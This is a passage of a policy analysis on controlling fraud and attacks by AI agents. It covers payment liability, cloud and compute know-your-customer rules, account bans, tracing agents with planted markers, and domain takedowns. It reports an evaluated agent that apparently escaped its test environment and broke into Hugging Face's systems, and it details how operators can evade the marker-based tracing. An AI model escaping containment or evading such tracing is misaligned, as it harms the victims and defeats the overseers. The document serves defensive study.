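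In Abbasova's example, a small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A criminal sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use different bank details, and the agent pays the criminal. The owner did not personally approve the payment. British law offers two ways to recover the money, and neither clearly applies:

- **A refund for an unauthorised payment.** A payment is authorised if the customer consented to it, and customers can consent in advance. The bank can argue that the owner did so by giving the agent permission to pay invoices. The owner can reply that this permission did not extend to following a criminal's instructions.
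- **A refund for APP fraud.** The business is small enough to qualify. But the rules describe a criminal who deceives "a consumer", and here the criminal deceived software.

Oxford Law Blogs (2026) identifies the same gap. Refunds for authorised push payment (APP) fraud exist because consent given under deception counts for little. Someone whose agent was deceived made no judgement about the payment at all, so it would be odd to protect them less.

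The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might use the APP rules as a model for rules on agents. That would give banks a reason to develop better checks, but a bank may be less able to prevent the loss than whoever built the agent. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* points out that one payment could involve an AI provider, a wallet, a bank, a seller and several data suppliers. Each may have a contract that makes someone else responsible. If all those contracts are enforceable, the customer bears the loss, and none of the companies has a financial reason to prevent the next one.

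The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to begin a formal consultation on its refund rules in December 2026. If the consultation included payments made by AI agents, the regulator could settle how the rules apply to them before they become common.

Agents can also lead customers to fake shops without making the payment themselves. After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, criminals set up copies of its website. According to Abbasova, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shoppers. A shopper who paid one by bank transfer could claim a refund under existing rules, because the criminals had deceived a person.

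### What does the 370% rise measure?

Abbasova also cites a 370% increase in British fraud reports that identify AI as a factor. The figure comes from the 2025–26 assessment by Report Fraud, the national reporting service. The City of London Police, which published the assessment, put the increase at 395%, from 193 reports to 956. The losses reported rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

These are reports in which the victim thought AI was involved. They most often concerned investment fraud, typically with a fake video of a celebrity. We can therefore learn almost nothing about agents from the figure, because an agent could run a scam from start to finish without the victim noticing any AI. Reports may also have risen partly because people have become more aware of fake videos.

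The reported level is probably too low for the same reason. In the United States, the FBI received 22,364 complaints connected to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That is about 5% of the more than $17 billion victims reported losing to cyber fraud. The FBI said even this could be an underestimate, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Neither country's figures can show whether payment controls work better or worse against agents.

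### How much of the Binance money did anyone stop?

On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The theft tested how quickly companies can trace and freeze money when they try. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI published a list of the group's wallets and joined other US agencies in asking exchanges and other crypto companies to block payments from those wallets.

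By the following afternoon, Binance said its partners had frozen about $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026). Elliptic, a company that traces crypto payments, put the frozen amount at $2.85 billion, or 44% of the $6.43 billion it believed the hackers had stolen.

The freezing then seems to have stalled. Elliptic's total was already $2.85 billion in early November and was unchanged on November 22, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets that Elliptic linked to the theft. Investigators had traced this money but not frozen it, so tracing worked better than freezing.

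Whether stolen funds could be frozen depended largely on the type of token. Tether and Circle froze stolen stablecoins, according to *FBI: North Korea behind $6bn Binance hack* (Reiner, 2026). The hackers got around the freezes with decentralised finance, which uses trading programs that run on a blockchain without a company in charge of each trade. They converted most of what they moved into ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

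Frozen money has not necessarily been recovered. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* reports that in November the US Department of Justice obtained a court order to freeze or seize $1.2 billion. This sum may overlap with what companies had already frozen. Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered.

Even so, 44% is far above the fraction of 1% that authorities usually intercept. Conditions were unusually good, because the victim noticed quickly, the payments were on public ledgers, and the amount was large enough for several federal agencies to act at once. A customer who loses £700 to a fake shop may not notice for weeks.

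The hackers moved the money through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, in more than 40,000 transactions. Many seemed automated, but Radar Digital reports that Elliptic found no evidence of AI agents making the decisions. After the first few days, ordinary software was enough to move the money faster than most of the companies could keep up with. An agent might help a less skilled thief do the same, but it could not unfreeze a stablecoin.

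### When financial controls have worked

Britain tried both publicising firms' fraud figures and making firms liable for refunds. From October 2023 the Payment Systems Regulator published how much fraud passed through each large banking group and how much the group refunded. Frontier Economics found that banks used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but that publication had little direct effect on their efforts to prevent fraud. Having to pay half of each refund had a clearer effect, especially on firms that had been receiving the most stolen money.

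Liability for refunds gives companies a reason to prevent fraud only if they bear it. In the first half of 2026, 58% of APP fraud cases started on online platforms and another 16% on telephone networks, but neither industry has to contribute to refunds. UK Finance wants both to do more and perhaps to pay. Its members would benefit from sharing the cost of refunds, but the British results support its argument. Platforms would have more reason to check advertisers if they owed part of the refund when a fake shop found customers through their advertisements.

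Controls need to work quickly because a criminal can forward a bank transfer within minutes. In 2024–25, the authorities took an average of 2.8 days to answer banks' requests for consent, which is quick for an investigation. A bank can hold the money while it waits for an answer, but an ordinary report filed after the money has left can only help someone trace it. The British firms that reduced fraud often did so by holding suspicious payments before any official was involved.

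Banks can act quickly only if they know what to look for, and each usually sees just one side of the fraud. The victim's bank sees an unusual payment by a long-standing customer, and the mule's bank sees money arriving in a new account. The National Crime Agency has been piloting an Online Crime Centre that would let banks, telephone companies, technology firms and the police share such information. Its effect on losses is not yet known.

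Model companies would be useful members of such a group. An agent that runs a scam has to tell its victims where to send the money, so the company hosting the model may have a record of the mule's account number. If the company only banned the agent, the mule's bank account would stay open for the next scam. If it could lawfully pass the number to the mule's bank the same day, the bank could hold the incoming payments, and the scam's operator would have to find another mule.

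## Can cloud and model providers cut off a misused agent?

A model company that finds a money mule's account number in an agent's records can also close the customer account the agent runs on. The company that rents out the agent's server can switch the server off. These are usually separate companies, and they know different things about their customer.

If the invented shoe shop's agent uses a hosted model, its $30 server only needs to hold the shop's pages and a small program that sends messages to the model and acts on its replies. Losing either the server host or the model provider stops the agent until the operator finds another. If the operator downloads an open-weight model instead, there is no model account to close, but the operator needs a more powerful computer and may have to rent one.

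### The case for checking who rents computers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing should run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They argued that rented computing is easier to control than chips that have been sold, because a cloud company can limit a customer's use or cut the customer off at any time, while a government can't easily take back chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, describes four jobs that cloud companies could do for regulators: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules.

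Both papers were mainly about companies that train the most capable models. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to exempt other customers. Such a threshold is reasonable for training, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, but it also exempts most people who misuse a finished model.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks without any such threshold. The notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, even for a free trial, an American cloud company would have to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's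 identity. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks, and the American company would have to drop any reseller that failed to fix known problems.

The proposal would therefore cover the shoe shop's $30 server only if a foreign operator rented it from an American company. It would probably not cover access to a hosted model, because it defines a cloud service as one where customers can run software they choose.

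Cloud companies could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect and stop abuse. The Commerce Department could also bar a specific foreigner, or all customers from a country, from American cloud accounts, but it would have to give companies at least 180 days to comply. That might be quick enough against a state-backed group that operates for years, but a fake shop could open and close several times before the ban took effect.

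A second part of the proposal would require cloud companies to report any foreign customer whose training work could produce a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. This part also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

In March 2025, AGORA still listed the whole rule as proposed. A much milder bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

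### The rules that did take effect

The US has instead tightened its rules on who can use advanced chips remotely. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to get a licence to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau, but attached conditions. The buyer must check its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, including military and intelligence ones. The exporter must also list any planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

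A broader rule followed in November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in another country, chips that it could not legally buy. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions this way.

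The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It measures computing in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together and those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

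These rules could slow a foreign company that wants to train or run large models, but they do little to stop someone who rents one server to commit fraud.

### How much computing does one agent need?

A model's parameters normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A very large open-weight model, with a trillion parameters at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, so it could hold the model with some room left for the agent's working data.

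Each H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and has a TPP of roughly 15,800. The whole server can therefore perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second and has a TPP of about 127,000.

The January 2024 proposal left the technical conditions for its training reports to later rules, so it contains no number to compare with these. A separate proposal that September would have required quarterly reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on fast-networked clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

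| Rule or proposal | What it applies to | How the eight-chip server compares |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, proposed January 2024 | Any foreign customer of an American cloud company | Covered if the renter is foreign |
| Training reports, proposed January 2024 | Foreign customers training certain large models | Not covered, because the model is already trained |
| Reports on models, proposed September 2024 | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Would need about 400 years at full speed |
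| Reports on clusters, proposed September 2024 | Clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second | About 1/12,500 of the threshold |
| Remote-access rule, in force November 2026 | More than 12 million TPP for companies from listed places | About 1% of the threshold |

Lowering the thresholds enough to catch this server would also catch many ordinary businesses and still miss smaller models. Chocron and colleagues built a hacking agent on Qwen 3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer can provide. The agent succeeded in 46% of its attempts at a set of practice break-ins. The exercises had been adjusted to be neither too easy nor impossible, so the figure doesn't predict success against real websites. It does show that a home computer can run a working agent.

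Identity checks suit agents better than training thresholds do, because the checks apply to small accounts. But there are many suppliers, so an operator who fails one check can try another hosting company, perhaps a bulletproof host. An operator with a suitable computer at home doesn't need to rent one. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, doubted in 2024 that authorities could reliably shut down computing that rogue agents had hidden.

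### What does a model provider see?

When an agent uses a hosted model, the provider receives the text the agent sends, returns the model's reply, and links both to an account. If the agent reads an email from a customer, the provider usually receives the email too, because the model has to read it to answer.

But the provider doesn't see everything the agent does. The operator's own software carries out the model's instructions, and it can edit incoming messages before passing them to the model. If the shoe shop's agent asks the model to write a refund policy, the provider sees the policy but may never learn the shop's address or whether anyone received a refund.

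A provider that suspects misuse can warn the operator, slow the account down, suspend it or close it. After closing an account, the provider has to recognise the same person if they come back, as a bank does. A bank can compare identity documents, but a model provider that requires only an email address and a payment card has less information to check. It may still recognise internet addresses, payment details or instructions to the model that the person used before.

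Bans are more effective when the provider recognises the operator's new accounts quickly. Suppose a provider takes ten days to notice a misused account, and the operator takes two days to replace it. The agent is offline for two days in every twelve, or 17% of the time. If the provider learns to recognise the operator's new accounts within a day, the agent is offline for two days in every three, or 67% of the time, and the operator has to buy accounts four times as often.

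The operator of the research platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 returned within days, so a replacement time of two days is plausible. Spare accounts would reduce it to almost nothing. An operator who uses stolen keys or a reseller also leaves the provider with no identity to record. The provider can close the reseller's account, but that also cuts off the reseller's other customers, some of whom may be honest.

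### Why victims can't tell whom to call

Providers would find misused accounts faster if victims could report them. But a victim usually doesn't know which model an agent uses, let alone which account, and a provider may have no way to tell which of the millions of conversations in its records the complaint is about.

A 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, shows how this gap slows an investigation. After noticing that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, the agent had escaped the restricted environment where OpenAI was testing it.

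Hugging Face had records of the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the source, and OpenAI's records of the evaluation didn't show the attack as Hugging Face saw it. The companies established what had happened only when their investigations connected. This should have been a fairly easy case, because OpenAI was both the model's provider and the agent's operator and had no plan to attack anyone. A criminal who rents a model from one company and a server from another would be harder to trace.

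### Tracing an agent with a marker

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two sets of records. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, shows the agent something recognisable and asks model providers to look for it.

With the shoe shop, it could work like this:

1. **The investigator plants a marker.** Posing as a customer, the investigator asks about an order with an unusual reference number. The agent passes the message to its model so that it can reply.
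2. **The investigator notes the time.** The message arrived at 14:05, so the search can cover a few minutes on either side.
3. **The investigator asks the providers to search.** Each provider that takes part receives the reference number and the time window.
4. **The providers check their records.** They search the conversations that were active in that window. Other customers' conversations stay with the provider.
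5. **A provider finds a match.** It identifies the account, and can then warn the operator, close the account or preserve the records for a court order.

The investigator can't always write to the agent directly. If the agent is moving through a company's servers, the investigator can leave a marked file on a server it seems likely to reach next, and record when the agent opens it. If the investigator guesses the wrong server, the agent never reads the marker and the search finds nothing.

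An unusual reference number works well when the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search recovered every number that reached the model, but some never reached it because many agents summarise a web page before the model reads it. When another language model wrote the summary, the types of marker that survived best each still got through more than 60% of the time.

A criminal operator can defeat this kind of marker by rewriting every incoming message. Chocron and colleagues therefore developed a second kind, which relies on meaning and style. For example, the investigator might write as an impatient customer who keeps changing the subject. Many customers are impatient, so one trait is weak evidence, but few conversations in a short period will have the same random combination of five traits.

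### How well did the markers work?

The team tested these combinations in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial chats between people and an assistant. For web browsing, they planted traits in real pages from a public archive and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For hacking, they used the agent and its 15 practice break-ins.

The table shows the results with five traits. A match required at least three of them in conversations and four in the other settings. "Rephrased" means the operator's software reworded everything without a list of traits to look for. "Targeted" means it had the full list of possible traits and rewrote any it found.

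| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found, rephrased | Found, targeted | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Practice break-ins | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The weakest result is for conversations, which matter most for scams. An operator who knew the list of traits could hide about four in five of the marked chats. Using nine traits helped a great deal. In a separate test with nine traits, targeted rewriting reduced the share detected only from 100% to 84.7%.

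The rewriting also made the agent worse at its job. It more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. If a shop's agent loses a quarter of the order numbers and shoe sizes, customers will get annoyed and dispute their payments sooner.

An operator who doesn't want to rewrite messages could ignore any that contain too many of the possible traits. But ordinary messages contain them too, so at a strict setting the operator would ignore 84% of unmarked conversations or 46% of unmarked web pages. The shoe shop could hardly ignore that many customers, though a spy who needs to read only a few documents might accept the loss.

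Even a low rate of false matches is a practical problem. If a provider has 10,000 conversations active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter rule requiring six of the nine traits cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but finds only 79% of marked conversations.

The investigator could write to the shop again with a different set of traits and look for accounts that match both times. If the errors were independent, requiring both matches would almost certainly eliminate all 20 wrong accounts and still find the right one about 62% of the time. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because an honest shop with many impatient customers could match twice. A provider should therefore review the matches before closing an account, as Chocron and colleagues recommend.

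None of the tests searched a real provider's records. The conversations were artificial, and the false-match rate for break-ins comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and break-in tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to work with and may have improved the results. The method also works only if providers cooperate, keep their records long enough and answer quickly.

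Even a correct match only identifies an account, which isn't always the operator's. In the case of the activist who used stolen keys, the search would have led to the keys' owners, who could still have cancelled them.

### How much control do open-weight models remove?

Model providers seem to have more power to prevent misuse than the businesses and individuals who deploy agents. A provider can change or restrict a model that thousands of agents use, while a deployer controls only its own agent. When the misuse is deliberate, the deployer is the person the rules are meant to stop.

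The EU's AI Act divides duties among the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system with it, and the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each of these parties knows. They find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas the voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models calls for extensive measures against it. Most of the Act's detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which many agents are not. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

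A developer can't cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded. This is a serious limit, but some ways of using an open-weight model still involve a company that could refuse service.

| How the operator runs the model | Who can read the requests | Who can cut off the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight model from a hosting service | The hosting service | The hosting service |
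| Open-weight model on a rented server | Usually only the operator | The cloud company |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own computer | Only the operator | No model or cloud company |

Hosting services for open-weight models keep accounts and can keep records, so the marker method could work with them too. But they are easier to replace than the developer of a closed model, because several may offer the same model. An operator banned by one can move to another without changing the agent's instructions or accepting lower quality.

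Running the model on a rented server hides the requests but makes the purchase more noticeable, because a server with eight advanced chips costs far more than the shoe shop's $30 server and fewer companies rent them out. A cloud company could reasonably ask more questions of a new customer who wants one than of someone hosting a website. It still might not learn much, because a fraudster can give the same answers as a small software company, and the traffic from their models looks much the same.

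An operator who runs a model on a good gaming computer can write messages to customers all day without a model provider or a cloud company. The shop still needs its domain, its hosting and its bank, which leaves those services as the remaining chokepoints. Losing a hosted model would probably leave the shop with a worse assistant, since a nine-billion-parameter model makes more mistakes than the best hosted ones. But fake product descriptions and polite replies about delivery don't need the best model. It probably helps more in a long break-in, where one error can expose the attacker, so bans by model providers are likely to hurt ambitious hackers more than ordinary fraudsters.

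## Do takedowns of domains, servers and criminal services last?

A fraudster who runs a model at home can still lose the web address of their online shop or the server that hosts it. Both are cheap to replace, but a takedown can do lasting damage if customers don't follow the shop to its new address. Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns since 2008, and most of those effects faded within weeks or months.

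### Who can remove what?

A registry runs all the domains with one ending, such as .com or .ru, and registrars sell those domains to the public. Either the registry or the registrar can suspend a domain so that it no longer leads to the site. The pages stay on the server, though, and the operator can attach a new domain to them.

| Who acts | What they can remove | How the operator can recover |
|---|---|---|
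| Registrar | Domains it sold | Buy another domain elsewhere |
| Registry | Any domain with its ending | Buy a domain with a different ending |
| Hosting company | The server and its pages | Copy the pages to another host and keep the domain |
| Upstream network, which connects the host to the internet | Everything on that host | Move to another host |
| Court | Anything that companies in its country control | Use companies in other countries |

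When a criminal has broken into an honest company's website and added a fake page, suspending the domain is the wrong remedy because it would take the whole company offline. The host or the site's owner has to remove the page instead, as Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *INFERMAL*, a study of malicious domains.

### Disconnecting a whole host

On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected McColo, a hosting company in California, to the internet cut it off. McColo's customers controlled six large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and used them to send spam. Complaints to McColo had achieved little, but the two companies acted after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

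*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped sharply as soon as McColo went offline, while ordinary email stayed fairly steady. According to reports at the time, worldwide spam fell to as little as a third of its earlier level.

The spam that remained was harder to filter in some ways. Lists of known spam computers caught a smaller share of it than before. Rejecting messages to addresses that didn't exist had stopped up to 900,000 emails a day for some of the provider's customers, but now stopped only about 50,000.

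By early February 2009, Hines (2009) was already describing the improvement as over in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had returned to its old volume, although 87% of the regions that sent it had seen some reduction. The shutdown had cut the botnets' controllers off from the hijacked computers but left those computers infected.

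McColo was an unusually easy target because six botnets depended on this one host, which relied on two networks. The botnets' controllers probably chose it for convenience, since they or their successors found other hosts within months.

### Removing domains in bulk

Domain companies have tried both stricter rules for everyone and suspensions aimed at particular sellers. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) studied an example of each in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*.

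For much of 2007 and 2008, a domain ending in .cn cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in large numbers. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents and restricted who could register. The lowest price rose to about $10. Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost immediately, but they had enough in stock to keep using them for about six weeks. From mid-January they were registering Russian .ru domains at the old rate, and the total volume of spam didn't change.

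The suspensions came from eNom, a large registrar that critics had accused of ignoring complaints. In September 2010 it agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues identified 1,223 pharmacy domains at eNom that spammers had advertised that September and October:

- eNom suspended 825 of them, or 67%.
- The sellers moved 151 to other registrars. Of these, 100 went to the same registrar within three days, and all 100 belonged to RX-Promotion, one of the pharmacy programs that had used Azerigazbank.
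- Another 190 stayed active, and 57 disappeared from the .com records.

eNom suspended two thirds of the domains, but it had sold only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the sample. Most of the suspensions also came late, on December 22, at least seven weeks after the spam that Liu and colleagues had collected. They cite research on another spam operation in which the average domain was in use for less than six days. The spammers had therefore probably already finished using many of the suspended domains.

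### Booters: many interventions in one market

Takedowns are hard to compare when each involves a different crime. Booters are websites that sell attacks which flood a target with traffic. They allow a better comparison because the same market has faced frozen payment accounts, an advertising ban, arrests, police warnings and several rounds of seizures. A subscription costs from a few dollars to about $20 a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

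The payment intervention came first. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) monitored the PayPal accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks in 2014 and then began reporting them to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. The average life of an account fell from about eight days to three, and the share of time that booters were unable to take PayPal rose from about 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

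One booter largely avoided interruptions by going through 22 new PayPal accounts, which lasted less than two days on average. An agent might make replacing accounts less tedious, but the booter would still lose whatever money PayPal froze.

Customers were less willing to change how they paid. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that only 11% of the PayPal customers of vDOS, a large booter, switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators in 2016.

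Collier and colleagues measured how the later interventions affected attacks. They used decoy servers, which look like the badly configured machines that booters exploit, to count attacks. They compared each week's total with a statistical forecast that allowed for long-term growth and school holidays, when attacks usually rise. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used similar methods to study two police operations in 2022 and 2023, and added data from a network security company and from the booters themselves.

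| Intervention | Measured effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal freezes accounts, 2014 | Time without PayPal rises from 20% to 63% | While the researchers kept reporting accounts |
| HackForums bans booter advertising, October 2016 | 30% fewer attacks than expected | 13 weeks |
| UK police buy warning adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Attacks on UK targets stop growing | Until about August 2018 |
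| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% fewer attacks than expected | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% fewer attacks than expected | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20 to 40% fewer attacks | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic records from a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 seizures. One of the seized booters soon returned with a new domain. Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp's team found a smaller effect than they did because it did not adjust for the season.

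Prison sentences had no consistent effect. Attacks fell for three weeks after one court case and eight weeks after another, but the second coincided with other disruptions. Police action can also provoke criminals. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for about four weeks.

### Why did some interventions last longer?

Customers used HackForums to find booters, compare them and complain about the bad ones. When the forum's owner banned booter advertising, many booters lost this way of reaching customers at the same time, although their domains and servers were unaffected. A replacement forum opened a few months later but had attracted only about 800 members by the time it closed in 2018. The ban may not account for the whole effect, because police had arrested the operators of vDOS seven weeks earlier.

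The breadth of an operation matters too. Webstresser was the biggest booter when police seized it, but its customers had plenty of others to choose from. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters at the same time. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

In December 2022 police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five returned, typically within 19 hours, but their new domains attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks nevertheless recovered within about six weeks. Two major booters that accounted for more than half of all the attacks that booters reported survived, and new small ones filled the gap.

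Even the six-week fall in attacks may not have been entirely due to the police. In two of the four datasets, attacks also fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures.

The operators who stayed in business got better at recovering. When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, nine of them for the second time, all 11 came back. The typical booter got its site working two hours after registering a new domain, down from eight hours in December 2022. Fewer of them used American domain companies, which had helped with the seizures.

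Changing domains would probably hurt fake shops less than booters. A booter sells subscriptions, so it loses money when regular customers can't find it. A fake shop doesn't rely on repeat customers. It finds new victims through advertisements and can link the next advertisement to a new domain. Advertising and search companies may therefore be better placed than registrars to stop fake shops. There is some evidence for this, as booters almost vanished from search results after Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests.

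The British warning adverts are less useful as a model. They cost only a few thousand pounds and told people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Many young customers apparently hadn't known this or had assumed that nobody cared. Such a warning is less likely to deter someone who sets up a shop to sell shoes that don't exist, because that person already knows it is a crime.

### Ransomware and malware

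Police operations against more serious crime have had mixed results too. Vu and colleagues note that the ransomware group LockBit reappeared one week after Cronos, an international operation against it. A quick return is weak evidence of failure, because many booters returned within a day and still lost most of their visitors. To judge Cronos, we would need to know how many victims LockBit attacked afterwards and how much they paid.

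Malware that has already spread is harder to remove than a website. Defenders took control of the domains that directed Conficker, one of the largest botnets, but millions of computers were still infected years later. Many routers were also still infected with the VPNFilter malware two years after it was disrupted. A takedown of this kind stops the current operators from giving orders, but anyone who can reach the infected machines later may be able to use them again.

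### The economics of bulletproof hosting

McColo depended on two networks, but the bulletproof host MaxiDed had hundreds of suppliers, so no single one could shut it down. If those suppliers acted on complaints faster, MaxiDed would have to replace more servers and either absorb the cost from its slim profit margins or charge its customers more.

Whether higher prices would hurt those customers much depends on what they earn. For their booter study, Karami and colleagues rented two attack-capable servers, at $35 and $60 a month, that hosting companies had advertised on criminal forums. Both servers used the same American network. A busy booter would need dedicated servers at about $300 to $500 each.

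vDOS reportedly made more than $600,000 in two years, or about $25,000 a month. If it rented five dedicated servers at $500, they would take a tenth of its income, and doubling the rent would take another tenth. That would be annoying but affordable. The same increase could finish a small booter that earns a few hundred dollars a month. Karami and colleagues suggested putting pressure on cheap hosts for this reason, though they doubted that costs would rise much without an enormous effort.

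Sanctions put pressure on a host through its banks and suppliers. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian bulletproof host, barring Americans from doing business with it. In November the Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said was a front Aeza had used to move its internet infrastructure after the July sanctions. This shows that Aeza could adapt within months, but not how much the move cost. If sanctions work, the price of bulletproof servers should rise.

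### What attracts criminals to a registrar?

Most takedowns happen after a criminal has bought the domain. Registrars could also make their domains less attractive to criminals to begin with. The INFERMAL study looked for the features that criminals prefer. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system and accredits registrars, funded the study.

Nosyk and colleagues started with 534,000 web addresses that appeared on three phishing lists between August 2023 and January 2024, and narrowed them down to about 28,000 domains that criminals seemed to have registered themselves. They compared registrars and domain endings on 73 features, including price, payment methods and identity checks. The final analysis covered just over 29,000 domains, half of them harmless, according to ICANN (2025).

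| Feature | Difference in malicious registrations |
|---|---|
| Each dollar off the price | 49% more |
| Free services such as web hosting | 88% more |
| Software can register domains or create accounts | 401% more |
| Strict registration restrictions | 63% fewer |

A 401% increase means about five times as many. If the price effect compounds, as it normally does in this type of model, a $3 discount would be associated with about 3.3 times as many malicious domains (1.49 × 1.49 × 1.49).

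These are associations, so they don't prove that a registrar would lose four fifths of its phishing domains by switching off its software access. Registrars that offer such access may also be larger, cheaper or more careless. Because honest customers also like low prices and automation, the researchers ran a second analysis comparing malicious domains with harmless ones. They found that discounts attracted criminals more than they attracted honest buyers. Restrictions on registration, such as identity checks or rules that only people in a certain region or profession can use an ending, were associated with about a 19% lower chance that a domain was malicious.

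Registrars can also limit automation without banning it. GoDaddy, for example, now requires customers to have at least 50 domains in their accounts before they can use software to check which domains are available. This inconveniences new small businesses as well as new fraudsters.

The study found that faster takedowns had little effect on where criminals registered domains. A phishing site can steal enough passwords in a few hours to pay for its domain, so a criminal may not care whether it lasts one day or three. However, to be sure that domains were malicious, the study counted only those that a registrar or registry had removed within a month. Registrars that never remove anything would barely appear in the data. The finding is therefore better evidence about small differences in speed than about whether it matters if registrars act at all.

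Higher prices and restrictions can also move criminals elsewhere, as the Chinese rules did. The INFERMAL results show where criminals prefer to register domains, but they don't show how many would give up if registration became less attractive everywhere.

### ICANN's contract changes

Only a rule that covers most registrars could prevent that kind of displacement. ICANN can use its contracts to set one for generic endings such as .com and .shop. Before April 2024, registrars were expected to deal with complaints, but the contracts did not clearly define what they had to do or how soon. Amended contracts now require registrars and registries to act against malicious domains. These rules do not cover country endings such as .ru and .cn.

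GoDaddy Corporate Domains' *Corporate Domains Briefing* (2025) reports that the changes led to action against more than 5,400 malicious domains, and that three registrars received breach notices. It also gives a removal rate of over 90% for August to November 2024. That rate is encouraging, but a great deal of phishing could still succeed if most domains are removed only after people have fallen for them.

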